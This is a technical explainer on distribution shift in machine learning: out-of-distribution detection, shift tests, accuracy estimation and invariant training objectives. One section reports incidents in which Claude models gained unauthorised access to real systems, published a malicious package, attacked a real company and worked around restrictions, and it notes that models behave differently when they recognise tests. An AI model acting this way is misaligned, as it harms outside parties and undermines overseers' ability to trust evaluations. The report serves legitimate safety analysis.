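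An event can be rare without being especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined storm track forecasts from 2020 to 2024 by Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse than them for the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. An average over all storms hides this weakness, much as average accuracy hid the errors on waterbirds on land.

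Later results are more favourable to AI. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* evaluated three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. These models produce a range of possible forecasts with probabilities, as the leading physics-based system does. The two models set up for operational use improved on that system more near cyclones than for the world's weather as a whole. Learned models can therefore do well on severe weather. But most of the 178 cyclones resemble earlier storms, so the models could still do poorly on record-breaking events.

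The same evaluation found traces of the original training data in the models' forecasts. The developers had trained the models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and then fine-tuned them on data from an operational forecasting system. The storm strengths that the fine-tuned models predicted still followed the pattern in ERA5, although the relation between wind and air pressure matched the fine-tuning data.

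Whether an event counts as new also depends on the area considered. Unprecedented rainfall in one city may resemble storms from other regions in the training data. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a study by Sun and colleagues that examines this possibility for Dubai's record rainfall of 2024. Global weather data may contain relevant examples for such an event, but they can contain none for a storm stronger than any recorded anywhere.

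## Can a system tell that the context has changed?

A sepsis alarm or a weather model would be safer outside its training context if it could detect the change, because it could then defer to a doctor or a physics-based forecast. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that engineers can vouch for a self-driving car or a medical robot only within a defined set of operating conditions, so they need a way to detect when the system leaves them. A car built for Europe is outside those conditions when it encounters a Chinese traffic sign. A rare European sign is within them, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it for the model to learn it.

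Researchers treat this as three separate problems: deciding whether one input is unusual, whether a stream of inputs has changed, and whether the model's accuracy will fall. The answers can differ. A hospital's patients may be older on average than those in the training data without any one patient looking unusual. That change in age may not reduce the accuracy of a model that works equally well at all ages. And if a better treatment arrives, a model's predictions can become wrong even though the patients look the same as before.

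### Is this one input unusual?

The simplest detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs use the classifier's own confidence. A network gives each class k a number z_k and turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The confidence score is the largest p_k, and the detector flags any input whose score falls below a threshold. This can fail because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on. If a network trained only on cars and trucks is given an image of a dog and computes z = 6 for "truck" and z = 1 for "car", it outputs "truck" with 99.3% confidence.

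Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested confidence scores on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, but on average more than 60% of out-of-distribution (OOD) images passed too. Confidence can also be low for familiar inputs. ImageNet photographs that show several objects have more than one reasonable label, and the scores barely separated these photographs from OOD images, with an AUC of about 0.6. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), illustrate both errors with a network trained on handwritten digits, which is very uncertain about some digits but not about some pictures of clothing.

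Other detectors look at the features that the network computes before its last layer. Let e(x) be the list of features for input x, μ_c the average list for training images of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations where the training features vary little. A difference of 3 in one feature adds 9 to the distance if that feature has a variance of 1, but only 1 if it has a variance of 9.

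Feature distance fails when the network has not learned the features that distinguish new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use feature distance to pick out photographs of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, close to guessing. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs, so its features for the two animals almost entirely overlapped.

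A third approach models the inputs themselves. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over whole images, and images with a low density are flagged as foreign. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this test often fails. They trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a likelier image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and the house numbers 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph.

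Two other types of generative model behaved the same way, as did a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than house numbers. For a restricted type of model, Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the effect partly by the mean and spread of the two datasets. Suppose each value in a familiar image is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the values in foreign images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a perfect model of the familiar images gives the foreign ones a higher density, because their values lie closer to the peak. The average negative log-density is 1.04 nats per value for the foreign images and 1.42 for the familiar ones.

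### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues argue that such failures have a common cause, which better scores will not remove. Low confidence means that the network is unsure which of its known classes to choose. A large feature distance means that its internal representation is odd. Neither is the same as the input having come from elsewhere. If a fraction α of inputs are OOD, the odds that a particular input x is one of them are

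α · p_out(x) / ( (1 − α) · p_in(x) )

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and OOD inputs. A detector that has seen only familiar data has no information about p_out.

Improving a likelihood model of the familiar data can make it worse at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In an example with one feature, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns the same likelihood to −2 and 2, and gives an AUC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero assigns lower likelihood to larger values, and gives an AUC of 0.92.

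They also examined the usual remedies:

- **More scale.** Larger networks with more pretraining detect OOD images better. But even for a very large network pretrained on web-scale data, a linear classifier that had seen both familiar and OOD features still made errors of over 5% on a hard test, and ordinary detectors did worse than that.
- **Selecting features.** Keeping only the most informative directions raised the AUC of feature distance by more than 10 points on average. Finding those directions required OOD examples, and the best choice for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.
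- **An extra "anything else" class.** A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice.
- **Training the network to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most tests but cost over 10% in accuracy on altered versions of familiar images.

The last result points to a conflict between detecting a change of context and being robust to it. A good tissue classifier should give the same answer however a hospital stains its slides. But as it gets better at this, it becomes harder to tell from its answers that the staining has changed.

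The argument is convincing about what these scores measure, but a score can be useful without measuring exactly the right thing. Li and colleagues accept that the methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Detection is also much easier when examples from both contexts are available than when nobody has sampled the new one. The network that almost perfectly identified the source of Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays had been trained on images from both hospitals.

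### When detection is learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a detector that is trained only on familiar examples and must then sort a mixture in which a fraction α of the inputs are OOD. If the same input can come from either source, no detector can be perfect. They prove that even when the two sources share no inputs, no rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such problem. This is because a finite sample always leaves gaps between examples, and a gap could contain either unseen familiar inputs or OOD ones. When a tenth of the inputs are OOD, the bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error from calling everything familiar.

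Detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least some known size τ separates familiar inputs from OOD ones. Any input within τ of a training example must then be familiar, so the detector can accept those inputs and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training sample grows.

Suppose, for example, that familiar readings lie between 0 and 100 and that OOD readings are always more than 5 away from any possible familiar one. The range then splits into 20 intervals of length 5. If one training reading falls in an interval, the detector can accept every reading that occurs there, because none of them can be OOD. With 1,000 training readings, it would wrongly flag less than 1% of familiar readings on average, whatever their distribution. With ten such features, there would be at least 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, regions to cover, and 1,000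 examples would guarantee very little.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible without a known gap if the density of either kind of input cannot change too abruptly. They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have properties like these. A photograph has thousands of values, so such a detector depends on a network to compress it into features that leave a gap between the two kinds of input. The features in the experiment with cats and dogs did not leave a gap.

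### Has the stream of inputs changed?

A collection of inputs can reveal a change that no single input does. The standard tool is a two-sample test, which calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 5%, the difference counts as a shift.

The number of inputs needed to detect a change depends mainly on the size of the change. Suppose 10% of the patients in a large training set were over 60, and a monitor at a new hospital raises an alarm if at least 4 of the first 10 patients are over 60. If the share is still 10%, the monitor raises a false alarm 1.3% of the time. If the share has risen to 70%, it raises an alarm 99% of the time, so ten patients are enough. If the share has risen only to 15%, a monitor with a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about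 250 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the change. For a share of 11%, it needs about 5,700.

Images have too many values to compare one by one. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of condensing them first, and the best was to use the classifier that was already in place. Their method runs old and new images through it and compares the two sets of outputs for each class with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each class, let F_P(z) and F_Q(z) be the shares of old and new images with an output of at most z. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

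Z = max | F_P(z) − F_Q(z) |

With ten classes there are ten tests, each of which could give a false alarm, so a p-value must be below 0.5% rather than 5% to count as significant.

Rabanser and colleagues altered sets of handwritten digit images and CIFAR-10 photographs in several ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. They applied each change to between 10% and 100% of the relevant images. The table gives the share of shifts that the best method detected.

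| Size of the shift | 20 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 36% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 21% | 38% | 57% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 92% | 96% | 100% |

A monitor of this kind would probably detect within a day or so that a new scanner was inverting the colours of every image, but it could miss a slow drift for months. The tests also assume independent inputs, whereas neighbouring inputs in a live stream are often related. A hospital that tested every day at the 5% level would get a false alarm about every 20 days.

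Some real shifts are harmless, and with enough data a test will detect them anyway. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects from one range of angles as the old context and photographs from the remaining angles as the new one. The test detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate in the new context. They also found a shift between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had long treated as i.i.d. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the effect on accuracy was negligible.

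One suggested way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then have a person label the inputs it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model gets many of those wrong, the shift is probably harmful. In experiments, this required labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs.

### Will accuracy fall?

Estimating the loss of accuracy without any new labels would take less work. The model's average confidence is an obvious estimate of its accuracy, but networks are often overconfident in a new context. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction called average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses labelled examples from the old context, held out of training, to find a threshold t such that the share of examples with confidence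 scores below t equals the model's error rate on those examples. It then estimates the error rate in the new context as the share of new examples that score below t.

For instance, if a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 held-out examples, t is set so that exactly 100 of the 1,000 score below it. If 240 of 1,000 new examples score below t, the estimated error is 24%. The method assumes only that the number of examples scoring below t matches the number the model gets wrong, not that they are the same examples.

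Garg and colleagues compared ATC with two other methods. One uses average confidence as the estimated accuracy, and the other trains the same model twice with different random seeds and uses the rate at which the copies disagree as the estimated error rate. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The networks' confidence had been adjusted to match their accuracy in the old context.

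| Change of context | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews (Amazon) | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Non-living objects, kinds absent from training | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The first three results are good enough to be useful. The method is least reliable in the last row, where a warning would be most valuable. The classes there are the same but contain new kinds of object, and even the best estimate is off by 18 points.

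Garg and colleagues study a simplified model with one stable feature and one shortcut, similar to the bird shapes and backgrounds of Nagarajan and colleagues. They prove that, given enough data, ATC estimates accuracy correctly in this model no matter how the shortcut's reliability changes. But if the stable feature also becomes less clear in the new context, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

No method can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues prove that the old data and the new inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new context only if they also determine P(Y | X) there. Under concept shift, such as when a better treatment arrives, the model's error can rise while its confidence scores stay the same and a shift test on the inputs finds nothing.

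Even when the inputs do change, the same change can be consistent with different error rates. The flu rule from earlier detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of people without flu, so it flags 47.5% of patients in a training set where half are ill. If it flags only 6.7% of patients in a new group, and the flag is all anyone can observe, there are at least two possible explanations. Under label shift, flu has become rarer and the rule works as before on people with and without it. The share of patients with flu must then be 2%, and the error is 5.1%. Under covariate shift, patients the rule does not flag still have a 9.5% chance of having flu, as in training, and the error is 9.2%. Because the unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, no method can estimate the error correctly in both.

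Outcomes from the new context would show which case it is. A hospital usually learns within days or weeks which patients developed sepsis, but by then the model has already made its early predictions.

### Recognising a context and responding to it

Futoma and colleagues' statement that learned systems "typically cannot identify differences in contexts" is thus too strong as a general rule. It holds for a classifier that returns only a label, but not once a shift test is attached, at least when the change is large and visible in the inputs.

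Large language models are a further exception, because they can interpret evidence about their situation as part of a task. They can often tell whether they are taking a test or acting in the real world. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from cases in which this went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents involving Claude, the company's family of language models. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target as an exercise. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to real systems.

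One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, without the rest of the task, and they were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. The model could evidently interpret these signs, but it did so less accurately during a task that it could continue only if the system was not real.

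Recognising the context correctly did not guarantee a good response either. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but attacked it, assuming that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model first concluded that it was working on a replica of the whole internet, then realised its mistake and stopped at once, but in most reruns it carried on.

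The conditional-policies experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues showed the same gap in a much simpler form. Their model distinguished the two labels perfectly but gave useless answers under one of them, which shows that a model can use a difference in context to behave worse as well as better.

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating that the environment was a simulation. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems. If a model behaves differently in tests, its good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it will behave in use, for the same reason that low error at one hospital is weak evidence of low error at another.

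A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. According to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to persistence, meaning that the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not finish the task as given. On that account, Claude's main fault was working around restrictions, not mistaking real websites for tests. Unclear instructions may also have contributed, since Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by specifying the targets, permitted actions and limits on network access.

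## Training objectives designed for several contexts

ERM pools the training examples and ignores where each one came from. If every example is labelled with its context, such as the hospital or the camera, a training method can check whether a feature predicts the answer equally well in all of them. Dataset builders often throw this information away. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its makers shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the i.i.d. assumption hold for that test set, but it hides which features are stable from one writer to the next.

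Methods for domain generalisation, which means learning from several known contexts in order to perform well in an unseen one, try to use this information. Their usual goal is the rule with the lowest risk in its worst context:

minimise over h: max R_e(h), over all contexts e that might occur

Nobody can compute this maximum, because the training data cover only a few contexts. Zhao notes that the goal is also impossible if the answers in some possible contexts can be arbitrary. Every method therefore has to assume something about how new contexts resemble the old ones.

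### The Colored MNIST test

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to test such methods. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A random 25% of the labels are wrong, so a rule that reads every digit perfectly scores only 75%. Each image is also red or green, and the colour usually matches the label in training but usually contradicts it in the test.

| Rule | Error, training context 1 | Error, training context 2 | Average error in training | Error in the test context |
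|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 20% | 10% | 15% | 90% |
| Follow the digit | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The digit corresponds to feature A in the two-hospital case and the colour to feature B. ERM favours the colour because its average error is lower. The only sign in the training data that the colour may be unreliable is that its error differs between the two contexts.

### Lowest worst-group risk

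Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average risk with the risk of the worst group g:

minimise over h: max R_g(h), over the training groups g

Minimising the highest risk across the training groups produces a rule that does at least as well on any mixture of those groups as on the worst of them. The method assumes that the new context is such a mixture. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) applies the same idea to collections of decision trees, and notes that the method requires neither a causal model nor a set of features whose relation to the answer never changes.

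Group DRO does not solve Colored MNIST if the groups are the two training contexts. Predicting from the colour gives a worst error of 20%, compared with 25% for the digit, so group DRO still favours the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard conditions, minimising the worst risk amounts to ERM with different weights on the contexts. In Colored MNIST, the colour has a lower error than the digit under any weighting of the two training contexts.

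Group DRO works much better if someone knows the shortcut and labels it. If the groups are the four combinations of colour and label, the colour rule is wrong about every image in two of the groups, while the digit rule is wrong about 25% of the images in each group, so group DRO selects the digit rule. Sagawa and colleagues defined their groups this way for Waterbirds and for CelebA's hair-colour task, where the shortcut is gender.

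Group DRO can fail even with the right groups, because a large network can fit every training image and bring the loss close to zero in every group. On CelebA with standard settings, ERM and group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO, while average accuracy was 95.8% for ERM and 93.5% for group DRO. Small groups also tend to lose more accuracy between training and test, so Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune. This term is larger for smaller groups, so training puts more weight on the groups whose low training loss is the least reliable guide to test performance.

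### Equal risks across contexts

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises rules whose risk varies between contexts. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe the penalty as the variance of the risks:

minimise over h: average of R_e(h) + β · variance of R_e(h)

On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's error rates of 20% and 10% have a variance of 0.0025, and the digit rule's have a variance of zero. If risk is measured by error rates, the digit rule has the lower total once β exceeds 40, since the two totals are equal at β = 40 (0.15 + 40 × 0.0025 = 0.25). *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) also starts from differences in risk between contexts, for linear rules.

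This penalty assumes that a good rule is about equally accurate everywhere, which is false if some contexts contain harder cases. The diagnostic rule from earlier had a risk of 5.6% at one hospital and 15.2% at another with older patients. The variance of those risks is 0.0023, almost the same as for the colour rule, although the diagnostic rule uses no shortcut. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) gives a similar example, in which hospitals have different shares of smokers. It reports that such differences harm existing methods even when smoking has the same relation to the disease everywhere, and proposes correcting for them by reweighting the examples.

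### One predictor for every context

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, looks for features that call for the same predictor in every context. It splits a rule into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a predictor w, which turns those features into an answer:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must be the best possible predictor on top of Φ in every training context e

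Colour does not meet this condition. A red image has about an 80% probability of being labelled a high digit in one context and 90% in the other, so no single predictor based on colour is best in both. An image that shows a high digit has a 75% probability of getting that label in both contexts.

Solving this problem exactly is too hard for a neural network, since every candidate representation requires a separate minimisation in each context. In the practical version, Φ produces the final score and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1:

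minimise over Φ: Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If the score already suits context e, scaling it up or down cannot lower the risk there, so the slope is zero. The number λ sets the strength of this gradient penalty.

The colour rule that best fits the pooled data assigns a probability of 85%, so its score, the log-odds, is ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. That probability is too high in the context where the colour is right 80% of the time and too low where it is right 90% of the time. The slopes in the two contexts are 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 0.087, and −0.087, and squaring and adding them gives a penalty of 0.015λ. The best digit rule has no penalty, but its logarithmic loss summed over the two contexts is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour rule. The digit rule therefore has the lower total when λ is above about 19.

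Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on Colored MNIST with these results:

| Method | Accuracy in training contexts | Accuracy in the test context |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the colour-blind network, although no one specified that colour was the shortcut. It also extrapolated, since colour contradicted at most 20% of labels in training but 90% in the test. But the method assumes that the useful features relate to the answer in the same way in every context, and that the shortcut's relation to the answer varies between the training contexts. Zhao points out that if a shortcut is equally strong in all of them, the data contain no sign that it is unstable.

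### How many contexts IRM needs

Rosenfeld and colleagues analysed IRM in a model with unlimited data from each of E training contexts. In this model, stable features have the same relation to the answer in every context, while the relation between d environmental features and the answer changes. For linear rules, under mild conditions, IRM finds the best rule based on stable features if E is greater than d. If E is d or less, the best solution under IRM's objective uses environmental features, because a combination of them can look stable in all the training contexts.

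For example, suppose that two environmental features average 2 and 1 for ill patients in one hospital, and 1 and 2 in another. The averages for healthy patients are the negatives of these, and both features have a variance of 1. The sum of the features is equally informative in both hospitals, although neither feature is on its own. A rule based on the sum is right about 98% of the time in both and incurs no IRM penalty. In a new hospital where the averages for ill patients are −2 and −1, the rule is wrong about 98% of the time. A third training hospital would usually expose the problem, since a combination of two features is unlikely to be equally informative in three places.

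Colored MNIST is a favourable case because it has two training contexts and one obvious environmental feature. Photographs may have thousands of such features, but few datasets have thousands of contexts. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee that also required many contexts, but they considered this requirement pessimistic because two were often enough in their experiments.

For the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training contexts and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is almost the same as that of the ideal rule, which uses only stable features everywhere. With 1,000 environmental features, the constructed rule can differ from the ideal one on fewer than three in 100 trillion training inputs, yet match the ERM solution on nearly every input from a sufficiently different context.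 If the shortcuts' correlation with the label reverses strongly enough in that context, the constructed rule's error can exceed 97%. The same argument applies to risk extrapolation.

The proof shows that such a rule exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it. Even so, it means that a low IRM penalty does not by itself guarantee good behaviour in distant contexts. Training contexts that covered the full range of possibilities would rule out the bad solution, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM could be expected to do just as well with such data.

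An invariance requirement also has to apply to the right property. Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, studied an objective that arranges classes along separate directions in a network's features. They added the requirement that the same encoding be optimal in every training context. A representation based only on a shortcut can meet this requirement and still misclassify almost every example when the shortcut's relationship to the classes reverses.

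### When IRM and ERM should differ

Whether IRM improves on empirical risk minimisation depends largely on the type of shift. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compared how much data the two methods need in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020). Under covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and answers stays the same, both methods approach the same rule as the data grow, and neither has a clear advantage when data are limited.

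If the answer itself produces the shortcut, as in Colored MNIST, or if a hidden cause affects both the answer and the shortcut, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) approach different rules, and ERM keeps using the shortcut even with unlimited data. For the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, IRM gets within a distance of order √ε of the right rule with on the order of 1/ε² examples, so halving the distance can take 16 times as many examples. The number of contexts required also grows quickly with the number of inputs and the degree of the polynomial.

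Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better on the three in which the label or a hidden cause produced the colour. On the fourth, which had covariate shift, neither was clearly better.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation but had tested them with different networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them fairly. In its first version, they compared nine methods, including ERM, IRM and group DRO with contexts as groups, on seven image datasets. They held out one context at a time for testing and trained on the others. For each held-out context, they tried 20 random draws of each method's settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty strength. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

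Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM performed better than its reputation suggested. On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, its average accuracy was 67.5%, compared with 65.5% for the best published method. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and accept that these might improve rival methods too. When they gave all nine methods the same improvements, none beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point.

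The table shows average accuracy in the hidden contexts under three rules for choosing among the 20 draws. The last two columns give the results on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three contexts, with each hidden in turn.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training contexts | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
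| Each training context, left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the hidden context | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST almost disappears unless the experimenter can use data from the hidden context to choose the penalty weight λ. A weak penalty leads to the colour rule, which scores about 85% on held-out examples from the training contexts, while a strong penalty leads to the digit rule, which scores at most 75%. Choosing λ by accuracy on those examples therefore gives too weak a penalty. Leaving out one training context for validation does not help when colour agrees with 80% of labels in one and 90% in the other, because the colour rule still scores higher in whichever context is left out.

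People who need domain generalisation have no labelled examples from the new context, so they cannot use the selection rule that favours IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. If labelled examples were available, it might be simpler to train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that someone who wants to classify cartoons could collect a small labelled set.

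### Why ERM is hard to beat

DomainBed's result is strong evidence that these objectives do not bring a general improvement, but weaker evidence about cases where a shortcut's relation to the label reverses. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of the seven datasets, the context changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. Ahuja and colleagues' theory predicts little difference between IRM and ERM in such cases. Arjovsky and colleagues had argued in 2019 that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often stable, so ERM has a good chance of success.

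Models often do better in new contexts when they use all the available variables, including ones that do not cause the answer. *When Shift Happens* (2026) offers another explanation for this finding, based on hidden confounding, in which unrecorded causes affect both the inputs and the answer. If the non-causal variables carry information about these hidden causes, a method that discards them may hurt performance more than it helps.

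Zheng and Teng (2026) offer another explanation in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, arguing that large differences between training contexts help ERM too. They trained networks on Colored MNIST with two pairs of contexts and tested the networks where the colour contradicts 90% of the labels.

| Method | Test accuracy, colour wrong for 10% and 20% in training | Test accuracy, colour wrong for 10% and 50% in training |
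|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| Risk extrapolation | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| ERM on grey images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

ERM improved by 21 points, but only to the level of guessing. Where colour predicted the wrong label for 10% of examples, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 76.3%, as expected if the network relied less on colour. When Zheng and Teng widened the gap between the training contexts in steps from 10 to 55 points, ERM's test accuracy rose from 28% to 56%.

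However, widening the gap in this way also weakened the shortcut. The colour predicted the label correctly 85% of the time on average in the first pair of contexts and 70% in the second. The grey-image network was right about 65% of the time, so even at 70% the colour was slightly more useful than what such a network could learn from the digit. ERM would probably rely less on the colour as the colour's average accuracy fell, whether or not the contexts differed. Zheng and Teng's regression experiment has the same complication, because the contexts they added to increase the differences also had noisier shortcuts. All their experiments used synthetic data.

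IRM's score of 15.2% is far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues reported for the same pattern of colours and labels. Differences in tuning or implementation can evidently matter more than the choice between IRM and ERM.

### Shortcuts in text

In Grunenwald and colleagues' nine experiments, IRM did better than ERM whenever the shortcut reversed. To isolate the effect of the difference between contexts, they ran a follow-up that kept the shortcut's average agreement with the label at 85% and varied only the gap in agreement between the two training contexts. With no gap, the shortcut was equally reliable in both contexts, so IRM behaved like ERM. Even a small gap was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the gap widened.

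Another experiment used a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. Each model had to distinguish two professions, such as physician and nurse. The person's gender was the one more typical of their profession in 99% of cases in one training context, 80% in the other, and none in the test. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. ERM did worst on professions with similar descriptions, where gender was a more useful clue. For attorneys and paralegals, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

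These results are more favourable to IRM than DomainBed's, but Grunenwald and colleagues built their contexts so that the shortcut's strength varied. They cite earlier work in which IRM helped little when the contexts were ordinary genres of text, and more when the contexts differed in a known bias. Koh and colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage for IRM on the natural shifts in WILDS. Grunenwald and colleagues also trained only a final linear layer, which removed some of the freedom that Rosenfeld and colleagues exploit in their nonlinear construction.

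A final experiment shows why the penalty's strength is hard to choose even when IRM works. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, so that Morgan Freeman's name appeared mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly in negative ones.

| Method | Original reviews | Name agrees with the review | Name contradicts the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
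| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

For reviews that contain one of the names, IRM is more accurate than ERM only if the name is misleading in more than about 60% of them. In the two training contexts, the names were misleading in 0% and 15% of cases, so a developer would have no reason, based on the training data, to accept IRM's lower accuracy.

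## Can a system adapt to a new context?

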